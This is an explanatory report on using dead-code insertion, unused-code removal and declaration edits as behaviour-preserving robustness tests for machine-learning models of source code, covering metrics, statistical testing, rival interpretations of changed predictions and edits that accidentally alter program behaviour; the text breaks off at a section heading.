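# Dead-code insertion and other trivial edits as robustness tests for machine-learning models of source code

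## The edits and how a test with them works

Programmers use machine-learning models to name functions, flag likely bugs, explain unfamiliar files and, increasingly, repair faults in whole projects. To test such a model, researchers change the text of a program without changing what the program does, ask the model the same question again, and check whether its answer changes. After this kind of change, called a *behaviour-preserving edit*, the program gives the same outputs and has the same effects on every input. (Most papers call it a "semantics-preserving transformation".) If the model's answer changes, something other than the program's behaviour influenced it.

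Many edits qualify, such as renaming every variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. The mildest, called *trivial edits*, add or delete code that has no effect, or write a variable declaration differently. A programmer who saw one in a code review would probably consider it unimportant.

### One function in five forms

Here is a short Java method that adds up an array. It assigns `count` a value that no later line reads.

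```java
int sum(int[] a) {
    int count = 0;
    int total = 0;
    for (int x : a) total += x;
    return total;
}
```

The second form has an extra *dead store*, which is a value that the program assigns to a variable and never reads afterwards. (`count` was one already.)

```java
int sum(int[] a) {
    int count = 0;
    int total = 0;
    int spare = 42;
    for (int x : a) total += x;
    return total;
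}
```

The third has an *unreachable* branch. The line inside it would ruin the result if it ever ran, but it cannot run.

```java
int sum(int[] a) {
    int count = 0;
    int total = 0;
    for (int x : a) total += x;
    if (false) { total = -1; }
    return total;
}
```

The fourth goes the other way and removes the unused variable.

```java
int sum(int[] a) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int x : a) total += x;
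    return total;
}
```

The fifth keeps the leftover and separates the declaration of `total` from its first assignment. Separating them is a *declaration edit*, as is splitting `int a, b;` into two declarations or merging the two back into one.

```java
int sum(int[] a) {
    int count = 0;
    int total;
    total = 0;
    for (int x : a) total += x;
    return total;
}
```

All five return 15 for the array 4, 5, 6 and 0 for an empty array. Their text differs, and so does their *syntax tree*, the branching structure into which a compiler parses a program. *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which `int b=0;` and `int b;b=0;` mean the same but have slightly different trees. A model that takes the tree as input therefore receives a different input for each version.

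"Dead code" has two meanings, and research papers use the term inconsistently. In the narrow sense, it is code that can never run, like the body of `if (false)`. The wide sense also includes code that runs but whose result is never used, like `spare`. Compilers find the first kind by tracing which lines execution can reach, and the second by tracing which values later lines read. *Kaizen* (2026), which describes a tool for testing how well language models translate high-performance computing programs, uses the narrow sense, so its "dead code injection" adds only unreachable code. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of the field, defines the category narrowly but includes unused variables in it, although the assignment to an unused variable usually runs. This report uses the wide sense from here on because it covers both kinds.

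Dead code can take forms other than the two above. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), which studies whether large models can spot faulty restructurings of code, adds unused fields, unused imports and dead local variables. *Capture the Flags* (2026), which tests agents on computer-security puzzles, inserts unreachable loops that reuse the program's own variable names to make the added code more confusing.

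Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, define a code transformation as a function that turns source code *x* into an equivalent version *x′*, which produces the same output as *x* for the same input. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, so they design each type of edit to preserve behaviour as reliably as possible. The *Kaizen* tool checks programs after editing by compiling each one and running the developers' own tests on it. Neither precaution guarantees equivalence, and some published edits do change behaviour by accident.

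### The test

The underlying idea comes from ordinary software testing and is older than any of these models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) starts from the problem that testers often lack an *oracle*, a way of telling a right output from a wrong one. For example, if a program reports that the shortest route from c to a in a large network has length 34, it is hard to confirm that no shorter route exists. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest route from a to c must have the same length, and checking this takes only one more run. If the program reports a different number, it has a bug, even though the tester still doesn't know the true length.

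In another of their examples, which is closer to code edits, a tester runs a program that solves a system of linear equations, then swaps two of the equations and runs it again. The solution must stay the same even though the input has a different form. A *metamorphic test* checks a required relation between the outputs for two related inputs. Chen and his co-authors also pointed out that such tests reuse cases the program had apparently passed, which testers would normally set aside.

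For a model of code, the relation is that its predictions before and after the edit agree. Suppose a tester hides the name of the array method and a model predicts `sum`. The tester then adds `int spare = 42;`, changes nothing else, and runs the model again. The model passes on this pair if it predicts `sum` again and fails if it predicts a different name, such as `getCount`. Rabin and Alipour (2020), in *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, ran this procedure on millions of edited Java methods. Their dead-code edit inserts an unused string declaration at a random place in the method. Their opening example uses renaming, a heavier edit. A model correctly predicted the name `compareTo` for one method, but predicted `getCount` after the variable `other` became `var0`.

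The test doesn't require the correct answer, because the tester compares the model's output before the edit with its output after it. This is useful because labels for code are expensive, while unlabelled code is practically unlimited. However, the test can't detect an error that stays the same after the edit. A model that wrongly names the array method `closeWindow` both before and after the edit still passes.

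If the original program has a label, the label normally applies to the edited version too, so researchers can turn a benchmark of 1,000 labelled programs into a second benchmark of the same size with almost no extra work. Studies that report accuracy after an edit rely on the label still being correct.

Checking whether two answers match does not always work, because two correct patches for one bug can look quite different, and so can two good summaries. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) instead compares success rates on the original and the edited buggy functions, using the project's tests to check the patches. This reintroduces an oracle of sorts, since someone had to write those tests. Agents are also difficult to compare because their runs vary even without an edit.

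### What the models do, and what they are

Five tasks recur in this research. In *method naming*, the model receives the body of a function and proposes its name. In *summarisation*, it writes about a sentence describing what the code does. In *defect detection*, it usually gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a function contains a bug. In *output prediction*, it must state what a program returns for a given input without running it, so for the array method and the input 4, 5, 6, the only right answer is 15. In *issue repair*, the largest of the five tasks, it receives a fault report and the project's files and must produce a patch that passes the tests.

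The early models are neural networks built over syntax trees. code2vec collects paths that run through the tree from one leaf to another, turns each path into a list of numbers, weights them and picks a name from a fixed list. Its successor, code2seq, reads each path node by node and generates the name word by word. A third design, the gated graph neural network (GGNN), adds links to the tree that show, among other things, where data flows, and passes signals between neighbouring nodes. A dead store directly changes the input to all of these models, because it adds nodes and therefore paths.

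Pre-trained transformers such as CodeBERT came next. A transformer is a network that takes in code as a sequence of tokens, roughly words and symbols, and relates them to one another. Developers first train these models on a large body of unlabelled code, for instance by hiding tokens for the model to fill in, and then tune them for one task. Large language models use much the same design at a far larger scale, with both text and code, and can take on a new task from written instructions alone. A *coding agent* is a language model inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools to read, edit and run code over many steps.

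### Three ways to count

Write M(p) for the model's answer on program p, T(p) for the edited program, and y(p) for the correct answer. Over N programs the three usual measures are:

```
prediction change rate = #{p : M(T(p)) ≠ M(p)} / N

accuracy drop          = #{p : M(p) = y(p)} / N  −  #{p : M(T(p)) = y(p)} / N

worst-case accuracy    = #{p : M(T(p)) = y(p) for every edit T in a given set} / N
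```

Only the first measure needs no labels. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) call it "prediction change percentage" in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*. They divide by the number of edited programs, since one original can produce several. The third measure, worst-case accuracy, depends heavily on the set of edits. Adding an edit can lower it but never raise it, so a figure means little unless the set is reported with it.

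The measures can give very different results for the same experiment. Suppose a model gives correct answers for 80 of 100 programs. After an edit, 10 of its correct answers become wrong and 6 of its wrong answers become correct.

| | Correct after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

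Accuracy falls 4 points, from 80% to 76%, but at least 16 answers change. The model got 14 programs wrong both times, and it may have given different wrong answers for some or all of them, so the prediction change rate is between 16% and 30%. In a yes-or-no task it is exactly 16%, because there is only one way to be wrong. Worst-case accuracy is 70% if the set of edits contains only this edit and the option of leaving the program unchanged.

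McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether a difference between paired results, such as this 4-point drop, could be due to chance. It leaves out the 84 programs whose correctness stayed the same and compares the 10 that the model got wrong only after the edit with the 6 that it got right only after the edit. If the edit had no tendency to hurt or help, the direction of each of these 16 changes would be like the toss of a fair coin, and a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 6 would occur about 45% of the time (p ≈ 0.45 in the exact test). These 100 programs therefore don't justify concluding that the edit lowers accuracy. With 16 changes, the split would have to reach 13 to 3 before p fell below the usual threshold of 0.05. With the same proportions in a sample of 1,000 programs, the split would be 100 to 60 and p would be about 0.002.

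The test checks whether the 16 changes go mostly in one direction, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the edit caused all 16, whatever the p-value. A high p-value for the accuracy drop and a high prediction change rate can therefore occur together, and a paper that reports only one of them leaves out part of the result.

Something very like this happens in real data. Rabin, Bui and their co-authors sort every outcome into five kinds: correct both times, correct then wrong, wrong then correct, the same wrong answer twice, and two different wrong answers. On their largest Java dataset they inserted an unused string into about 371,000 methods, with these results:

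| Outcome after inserting an unused string | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Correct → wrong | 5.95% | 1.19% |
| Wrong → correct | 1.81% | 1.24% |
| Wrong → a different wrong name | 29.68% | 33.24% |
| Prediction change rate | 37.44% | 35.67% |

The edit changed more than a third of the answers from both code2seq and the GGNN. Code2seq's share of exactly correct names fell by 4.14 points, but the GGNN's rose by 0.05 points, so someone looking only at that figure would conclude that the edit had almost no effect on the GGNN.

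A change from one wrong name to another can still make a prediction worse. The same paper also reports an F1 score, which gives partial credit for each correct word in a name. The GGNN's score fell from 55.23 on the original test methods to 36.09 on the edited ones, so many of its new wrong names were apparently further from the correct names than the old ones were. The score for code2seq fell only slightly, from 59.19 to 56.64. The change rate counts all changed predictions equally, so it does not measure how much worse they became.

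Asgari and his co-authors found more than 60 differently labelled metrics in the studies they reviewed. Accuracy appears in 28.89% of the studies and a prediction change percentage in only 6.67% (three papers). Significance tests are rare. A more recent paper on hardware-description code, *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), counts correct-to-wrong changes separately from the overall change in accuracy, so that gains on some inputs cannot hide losses on others.

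### How common the edits are

The Asgari review covers 45 studies from 2019 to September 2024 and catalogues the 121 distinct transformations they use. Renaming is the most common, with 86.5% of the studies using it in some form. Dead-code insertion is second at 64.5% and has 27 variants, more than any other category.

The review's "trivial" category, at 36%, differs from the trivial edits defined above. It excludes dead-code insertion, which has its own category. It includes the removal of unused code and the declaration edits, along with others such as swapping independent statements, writing `a = a + b` for `a += b`, or replacing `i++` with `++i`. Removal and declaration edits together therefore account for at most 36%, and their real share is a good deal lower.

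The review cites only five studies for removing unused code and restructuring declarations, against 29 for insertion. For removing unused code, it cites Liu and colleagues (2021) and Quiring, Maier and Rieck, who both tried to mislead programs that identify who wrote a piece of code, and Jain and colleagues (2021), who used edited copies of programs to train a model. For splitting or merging declarations, it cites Liu again and Tian and colleagues (2021). For separating a declaration from its first assignment, it cites Tian and the journal version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues. The review may undercount slightly, since the fifteen operators in Zhang's paper also include deleting irrelevant code, but most of what is known about trivial edits still comes from studies of adding code.

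Insertion is popular partly because it is easy to apply. An unused string fits into nearly any method, and Rabin and colleagues could insert one into all but three of the 370,930 test methods in their largest dataset. A removal edit works only if the program already contains something unused. Insertion also lets the experimenter choose the added code, which can carry features borrowed from a program with a different label. Asgari and his co-authors suspect that this freedom explains its popularity.

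Most of the models in the review are now old. CodeBERT appears in 15 of the 45 studies, code2vec in 10, and GPT-type models in five. A later survey, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), repeats the finding that renaming and dead-code insertion are the most common edits. The 2026 studies of translation, refactoring and security agents still used dead code, but on far more capable systems.

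## Four readings of a changed prediction

Suppose a model correctly predicts that the array method returns 15 for the input 4, 5, 6. Someone then adds the line `int spare = 42;`, and the model changes its answer to 57. The method still returns 15, but the model seems to have added the 42 to the total.

Researchers interpret a changed prediction after a trivial edit in four ways. Some conclude that the model learned how code looks but not what it does. Some attribute the change to the edited code being unlike anything programmers write. Others suspect that the model had memorised the original code and that the edit removed the cue it relied on. Still others treat the cause as secondary, because people who depend on a tool need to know how often it gives different answers about equivalent programs. Several papers combine two of these views, but the views lead to different expectations about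 which edits will do harm and different advice about how to respond.

### The model learned surface patterns

Rabin and Alipour put this view cautiously and made no claim about understanding. When renaming a variable changed code2vec's prediction from `compareTo` to `getCount`, they wrote only that the model seemed to have "heavily relied on the variable name". They called the problem one of *generalizability*, meaning that a result that holds for one program should carry over to an equivalent one. They distinguished this from "robustness", which in image recognition concerns changes too small for people to see, because edits to code are visible.

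Later papers do make that claim. To write out the argument behind it, let B(p) be the behaviour of program p. As before, M(p) is the model's answer and T(p) is the edited program.

```
1. B(T(p)) = B(p)      the edit preserves behaviour
2. M(T(p)) ≠ M(p)      the model's answer changed
3. Suppose some rule g gives the model's answer from behaviour alone,
   so that M(q) = g(B(q)) for every program q
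4. Then M(T(p)) = g(B(T(p))) = g(B(p)) = M(p), which contradicts line 2
```

So there is no such rule, and something other than the program's behaviour affects the model's answers. A single changed answer is enough to prove this, and any edit that preserves behaviour will do, however odd. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. If its answers vary from run to run, the test has to compare how often the model gives each answer before and after the edit.

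If we also assume that the correct answer depends only on the program's behaviour, then both versions have the same correct answer, and a changed prediction means the model got at least one of them wrong.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, draw a much stronger conclusion. In the 2026 revision, they test nine language models on output prediction, using 479 contest programs from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 800 short functions from the CRUXEval benchmark. They rename variables, mirror comparisons (`n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2`), swap the two branches of an if-else, turn `for` loops into `while` loops, and "unroll" loops by moving the last one or two iterations to after the loop. None of the five edits adds dead code, so the study applies to trivial edits only by analogy.

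One of their examples is a function that starts with a one-element set called `arr` and adds to it while it has fewer than `n` elements. When `n` is 1, the loop never runs and the function returns 1. SemCoder, a fairly small model trained for code, gave the correct answer and explanation. With `arr` renamed to `eAJMfVcq`, it got both wrong.

On LiveCodeBench overall, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, solved 97.1% of the original programs, 72.4% after loop conversion and 29.0% after unrolling. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska interpret such results as evidence of "a fundamental lack of true semantic understanding". They also argue that larger models and more training code cannot fix this weakness, because the models lack formal rules about what code means.

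The unrolling figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The tables give the percentage of distinct programs that each model solved, but not the number of programs each edit could be applied to, and unrolling requires a suitable loop. After unrolling, each of the nine models keeps between 24% and 33% of its original score on both benchmarks. A model that solves a third of the programs and one that solves nearly all of them are unlikely to lose the same share through misunderstanding. A simpler explanation is that only about 30% of the programs had a loop to unroll, in which case GPT-5.2 may have solved nearly all the unrolled programs it received.

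Renaming can be applied to almost any program, so it gives a fairer comparison. Eight of the nine models scored higher after renaming than before, possibly because the study made up to two renamed versions of a program, which gave the models a second chance. The exception was Google's Gemini-3, which fell from 100% to 68.1% on LiveCodeBench, a drop that a shortage of suitable programs can hardly explain.

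In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the symbols of a small C-like language but change their meanings. The model is given formal rules under which, for instance, `+` subtracts, so `2 + 2` is 0. A model that follows these rules should answer 0, while one that relies on how code usually looks will still answer 4. Across 11 models, accuracy reached 90% under the normal rules and fell by as much as 40 to 60 points with altered rules and more complex programs. Thimmaiah and her colleagues conclude that models "often rely on pretrained lexical associations". These edits change the program's behaviour, so they are not metamorphic tests, and a person told that plus means minus would make mistakes too. But the results do show models following habit over the stated rules, as one would expect if they had learned surface patterns.

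### What one changed answer proves

The proof above rules out a model whose predictions depend only on a program's behaviour, but a model could still represent much of that behaviour and also be influenced by other things.

The imaginary model that answered 57 might also answer 44 for the input 1, 1 and 102 for 10, 20, 30. Each answer is too high by exactly 42, so this model is plainly adding up the array and making one specific mistake about one dead line. A second imaginary model has memorised the answer 15 from a tutorial that runs this method on the input 4, 5, 6. After the edit, it no longer recognises the method and guesses 12. Both models fail the same metamorphic test, but only the first has learned anything about what the method does.

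Changing the inputs as well as the code helps to tell such cases apart. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) argue that a model which truly understands a program should be right about it on all inputs. GPT-5.2 was right on 99% of the original CRUXEval inputs. When they varied the inputs, GPT-5.2 was right on every input for only 56% of the programs, while Gemini 3 Pro was for 97%. They also edit the code, pooling dead-code insertion with three other edits. They say it remains open whether the models rely on internal "world models" or "sophisticated pattern matching".

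That is a more defensible position than a "fundamental lack" of understanding, which would require showing that the models represent little or no behaviour. Part of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's study is evidence against such a lack, at least for the strongest models. Experts read the explanation behind every correct LiveCodeBench prediction, without knowing which model had written it, and labelled the reasoning as sound or flawed. For Llama 3.2, a small general-purpose model, 55.1% of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3, the figure was 0.2%.

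That result also has limitations. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska point out that the two strongest models came out after the benchmark and may have trained on it. A model's written explanation also does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Still, reading the explanations tests understanding more directly than counting changed answers does, and it separates the weak models from the strong ones.

### The edited code was unfamiliar

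One reading is that the model fails because its training data contained little code like the inserted lines. Models learn from code that people wrote, and people rarely write `if (false) { total = -1; }`. On this reading, the failure is weak evidence about whether the model can reason about ordinary programs, and developers can fix it by adding such code to the training data.

Earlier experiments had found that bug-fixing models could not repair edited versions of 20% to 35% of the bugs they could repair in the original code. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) reply that many of the edits are "unlikely to occur in real-world scenarios" and lead to "misleading conclusions". In their example, an edit renames a multiplication function's parameter from `val1` to `b5saeqw1`. They worry that researchers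 will work on weaknesses that no user would run into.

*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) compares several methods that search for edits that fool a model, and finds that the most successful ones also produced the least natural code. It suggests this is because "less natural perturbations may lead to Out-of-Distribution (OOD) examples", which are inputs unlike the training data, where models may do badly. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) requires the edits in its attack to look "natural to human judges". Two models became far more accurate against this attack after further training on examples it produced.

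Some older results also fit this view. Rabin and Alipour trained code2vec on three Java collections of increasing size and inserted an unused string into the test methods each time. The prediction change rate fell as the training data grew, from 39.97% with 9 projects to 35.8% with 800 and 31.21% with 9,000. However, the test methods also differed between the collections, and even with the largest, almost a third of the predictions changed.

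If unfamiliarity explains the changed predictions, stranger trivial edits should be more harmful. An unreachable branch with a strange body should do more harm than a leftover variable, which is common in real projects. Writing `int total; total = 0;` should have very little effect. Removing an unused variable should do no harm, because it produces the kind of code that reviewers ask for. If tidy edits like this one change predictions about as often as strange ones, unfamiliarity can't be the main cause.

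People who favour the surface-pattern view can reasonably reply that understanding is what lets someone cope with unfamiliar code. A programmer who has never seen `if (false)` before can still work out that the branch won't run, whereas a model that relied on surface patterns would fail whenever the text looked new. *SemRep* (2026), which trains models to rewrite code in equivalent forms, combines the two ideas by arguing that models which "overfit to surface-level syntax" will fail on code that departs from their training data. On that account, reliance on surface patterns is the reason a model fails when its input is unfamiliar.

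But understanding comes in degrees, and Orvalho and Kwiatkowska themselves note that people find renamed code harder to follow too. A model that reasons well about common code and badly about rare code is more like an inexperienced programmer than someone who can't program.

"Natural" is also hard to define. Three of the four senior developers whom Le-Cong and his colleagues interviewed were unsure what it meant for an edit to be natural. An edit may also look natural to a developer but be rare in a model's training data, or the reverse. And naturalness can't explain every changed prediction, because they also found that edits which developers judged natural changed the predictions for 8.8% to 29.4% of the bugs, depending on the repair model.

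### The model had seen the benchmark

Benchmarks often consist of public code, so a model's training text may contain the faulty function, the repaired version and perhaps a discussion of the difference. A model that has memorised the repair can reproduce it without identifying the fault. An edit changes the text that would trigger the memorised repair, so the model has to solve the problem from scratch. If it can't, its score falls, because memorisation had inflated the original score.

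*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* starts from this suspicion. De Koning and his co-authors found that edits reduce repair rates on an old, widely copied Java benchmark but mostly leave them stable on a newer one. They offer the test as a diagnostic probe and decline to call it "a definitive leakage detector". They also saw signs of a second problem, instability in some models on unfamiliar code. They inserted no dead code because they used only edits that developers had rated highly for naturalness.

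*Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025) uses dead code partly to check that a language model is "not just syntactically comparing the program" with a version from its training data. It asks models to find the faulty part of a program, edits the programs on which they succeeded, and asks again. The model under test writes the dead code itself. Code that a model has just produced is unlikely to be very strange to it, so a failure is harder to blame on unfamiliar input.

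Recall can only explain the loss of an answer that the model had memorised, so it is a poor explanation for much of what happened to the early networks. In Rabin and Alipour's tests of code2vec, the edits changed 10% to 43% of the correct answers but 38% to 73% of the wrong ones, depending on the edit and the dataset. When the model was wrong from the start, there was no memorised solution to disrupt. These answers look more like uncertain guesses that any small edit could change.

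It is also unclear how closely code must match the memorised text for a model to recall it. Adding `int spare = 42;` to a thirty-line function leaves the existing lines unchanged, while renaming every variable changes most of them. If a model can recall a repair despite small differences, one dead store should have little effect and thorough renaming a large one. If recall depends on the exact words just before the bug, one line inserted there could be enough to disrupt it. Until this is known, a drop in score after a small edit isn't clear evidence that the model memorised the benchmark, and a stable score doesn't rule it out. A comparison with code the model can't have seen is more informative than the drop alone.

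### The change measures reliability

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, give two reasons for testing coding agents with edited repositories. They begin with a practical one. If superficial changes affect an agent, "benchmark numbers may overstate deployment reliability". The second is the surface-pattern worry that shifts in behaviour would suggest the models rely on "shallow syntactic patterns rather than an understanding of program semantics".

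A changed prediction matters in practice whether or not the claim about understanding holds. A company that buys a coding agent will run it on its own code, which has its own leftover variables and imports and its own style of declarations. A benchmark score is useful to that company only if it carries over to code that does the same job but is written slightly differently. Rabin and Alipour had a similar concern about malware detection, and Spiess and colleagues ask how far a developer can rely on a model's predictions while debugging.

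Dropping the claim about understanding brings other obligations. Most importantly, the edits have to resemble those users will meet. A single bizarre counterexample is enough for the proof about behaviour, but an edit that occurs once in a million files hardly affects reliability, so Le-Cong's objection has more force here than against the proof. The exception is a setting with an opponent. Someone trying to slip malware past a detector will look for the one edit that works, however ugly, so the worst case matters there.

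The kind of change also matters. A user loses little when a model replaces one wrong name with another equally wrong name, and Le-Cong and his colleagues found that some edits led to better repairs. The accuracy drop is therefore usually a better guide to the effect on users than the prediction change rate, although a user who notices the answers changing may reasonably stop trusting all of them.

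A prediction may also change by chance, since an agent's runs vary even without an edit. Mahmud and colleagues warn that one failed run on the edited code and one success on the original are "not sufficient to conclude that the perturbation was the cause". They run each agent many times on both versions and compare the success rates, and the drops they find are mostly small. The same problem affects any study that retests only a model's earlier successes, as the fault-finding study does. If the model's answers vary between runs, some of those successes were lucky, and a few would fail on a second try even on unedited code.

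### Where the readings part

All four readings rest on the assumption that the edit doesn't change the correct answer. That assumption is safe for output prediction, where the correct output is still 15. It is less certain for naming or summarising a function, because an unused variable called `count` might be a fair hint about the programmer's intent. If the best answer did change, a model that changed its answer did nothing wrong, and none of the four explanations is needed.

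If an edit preserves a program's behaviour but changes the model's prediction, the model depends on more than behaviour. One such edit is enough to prove this, even if it was selected for its effect. Reliability depends almost entirely on how often predictions change under edits that were not selected this way. A model that changes its answer after one in a thousand of these edits may still be an excellent tool.

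It would also help to know which feature of the edit changes the prediction. The inserted code might contain misleading words, look strange, or just make the function longer. An effect from strangeness would favour the unfamiliar-input view, while an effect from misleading words would suggest that the model uses vocabulary as a cue, even in code that never runs.

The four readings also imply different results for newer models. If Orvalho and Kwiatkowska are right, the failures should persist however large the models become. If the cause is limited training coverage, the failures should become rarer as training data grows. If the cause is recall, the edits should keep lowering even strong models' scores on old public benchmarks, but not on new code.

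Training a model on edited programs is a more direct experiment. Almost any model can learn to ignore the particular edits it was trained on, so an improvement on those edits is weak evidence either way. Testing the model on a kind of edit it has never seen is more informative. If the improvement doesn't carry over, the model has probably just learned a few more patterns to ignore.

Finally, a model whose answers never change can still be useless, for example if it replies "no bug" to every program. *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore pairs edits that preserve behaviour with edits that alter it, and checks whether the model's answers stay the same under the first kind and change under the second. A model could still pass both checks by relying on a better set of cues, so people may well disagree about what an unchanged answer means, just as they do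 about a changed one.

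## Whether the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged

A changed prediction counts as a mistake only if the edit preserves the program's behaviour and the task's correct answer depends on that behaviour alone. Otherwise, the test can make a good model look brittle.

### Edits that change the program by accident

Mahmud and colleagues require the two versions to match in their outputs, external effects, exceptions, and whether they halt. Even an edit that looks trivial can break these rules.

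Take a C function that hands out ticket numbers:

```c
int next_ticket(void) {
    static int n = 0;
    n = n + 1;
    return n;
}
```

The word `static` makes `n` keep its value from one call to the next. Under the C standard's rules in *6.2.4 Storage durations of objects*, such a variable receives its initial value only once, before the program starts, so the function returns 1, then 2, then 3. Now separate the declaration from the assignment:

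```c
int next_ticket(void) {
    static int n;
    n = 0;
    n = n + 1;
    return n;
}
```

The assignment runs on every call, so every caller gets ticket 1. The edited function still compiles and passes a test that calls it only once.

Some declarations can't be split. `const int limit = 10;` can't become `const int limit; limit = 10;`, because a program may not assign to a constant. A C++ reference is a second name for an existing variable, and the draft C++ standard, in *9 Declarations*, requires the declaration to link the two. Any later assignment to the reference changes the variable it refers to. The compiler rejects both kinds of split, so these errors do less harm than the ticket one, as long as someone compiles the result.

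Removing an unused variable also removes whatever its initialiser does. Suppose a Java program starts reading a file with `String header = in.readLine();` and never uses `header`. The call moves the reader past the first row, so without it the program treats the column titles as data. Removing `int z = x / y;` can also change the program's behaviour, because the division throws an exception when `y` is 0, even if nothing reads `z`.

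Adding unreachable code can stop a Java program from compiling. Under *The Java® Language Specification* (Gosling, Joy and colleagues, 2013), a statement that execution can't reach, such as a line placed after `return`, is a compile-time error. Java rejects `while (false) { x=3; }` for this reason but accepts `if (false) { x=3; }` because, according to *14.19 Unreachable Statements* in an older edition, programmers use such `if` statements to switch parts of a program on and off.

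Inserting dead code is riskier in Python, because code that never runs can change what a function returns. A function containing the word `yield` is a *generator*, which produces values one at a time. If someone inserts `if False: yield` into a function that returns 15, calling it gives a generator object instead. Peters (2019), who wrote the original proposal for generators, explained on Python's bug tracker that he had chosen this behavior deliberately and had written tests to enforce it. Ewing (2021), in *Yield after the return in Python function*, adds that programmers sometimes use an unreachable `yield` to get a generator that produces nothing, so deleting it as dead code would break their programs.

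An ordinary assignment in an unreachable branch can also break a function. If a Python function reads a global variable called `total`, adding `if False: total = -1` makes `total` local to the whole function, so reading it raises an error. Mahmud and colleagues guard against such clashes by using variable names in their inserted dead stores that the surrounding function doesn't use.

They also had to deal with programs that inspect themselves, which programmers call *reflection*. Here is a small case:

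```python
def settings(width, height):
    border = 2
    return locals()
```

`locals()` returns every local variable with its value, so adding the dead store `spare = 42` above the last line makes the function return four entries instead of three. Adding a dead method can also change behavior, because some classes forward calls to any method they don't define to another object. If the experimenter adds a `close` method that does nothing to such a class, calls to `close` no longer reach the object that was supposed to handle them. Mahmud and colleagues skip these kinds of functions and classes, along with any other site where they can't establish from the code that the edit is safe. They need to be this careful because a single edited version of a project contains thousands of changes, so even a rare exception is likely to turn up.

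The disagreement over print statements is more open. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark that tests automated repair on edited versions of 164 faulty Java programs, includes inserting `System.out.println("log")` among its eight "semantics-preserving" edits. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska likewise describe the print statements in earlier studies as maintaining a program's semantics. By the definition above, these insertions change the semantics, because the program prints an extra line. This probably makes no difference to a repair benchmark whose tests check only return values, but a model that has to state what the program prints should change its answer.

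### What happened when researchers reused published edits

It is hard to know how common such accidents are in published work, but one group found many. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) wanted to improve models that detect vulnerabilities. They planned to give a model several equivalent versions of a function and combine its predictions.

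Hort and his co-authors found 28 publications describing 94 different edits, and 19 of the publications came with code. Four of those 19 offered several edits that worked on C or C++, 39 in total. The researchers applied each of the 39 to functions from Devign, a collection of 27,318 C and C++ functions from open-source projects, each labeled as vulnerable or not. They read up to 20 of the results for each edit by hand and rejected 23 of the 39 because those edits had changed what the code meant.

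One of the failures is a declaration edit. It moves the declaration of a loop variable into the loop:

```c
// before
unsigned i;
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) foo();
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) bar();

// after
for (unsigned i = 0; i < 10; i++) foo();
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) bar();
```

After the edit, `i` exists only inside the first loop, but the second loop still refers to it. The edit would have been fine if there had been only one loop.

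One bad result was enough to reject an edit, even if it worked on nearly every other function, so the 23 rejections out of 39 don't mean that 59% of edited programs in the literature are broken. Hort and his co-authors were also using the edits outside their original setting. Some came from studies of complete contest programs, while Devign contains single functions, a few of which include assembly code. The 16 edits that survived include dead-code insertion, which could be applied to all 2,732 functions in the test set, and a change to where local variables receive their first values, which could be applied to about 60% of them. Trivial edits can therefore pass this kind of inspection, but it is still worrying that a careful group couldn't trust published edits without checking them. None of the edits they kept came from NatGen, one of their four sources. Spiess and colleagues later based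 the four edits in their own study, including dead-code insertion, on NatGen, though for Python.

Hort and his co-authors used the 16 edits that passed to test two fairly small models, VulBERTa and PLBART. The models' predictions changed in 49% of cases, and combining the predictions didn't help. VulBERTa classified 64.71% of the original functions correctly, but a majority vote that included the edited versions was correct for only 51.43%. That is slightly worse than labeling every function safe, which would be correct about 54% of the time.

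The 49% is somewhat suspect, because two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time, roughly as they did here. VulBERTa's predictions changed on about 46% of the functions after an edit that only added whitespace. Its predictions may have been that arbitrary, but a fault in how the edited functions were fed to the models could produce the same pattern, and Hort and his co-authors don't investigate which it was. Their hand check of the edits is more useful.

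Faulty edits matter most in studies that search for an edit that fools the model. Suppose 1% of the edits in a collection change a program's behaviour, and a search tries 100 independent edits on each program. The chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A perfect model, which changes its answer only when the behaviour changes, could then be counted as failing on up to 63% of the programs. In a study that applies one random edit to each program, faulty edits would affect only about 1% of the results.

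### Checking the edits

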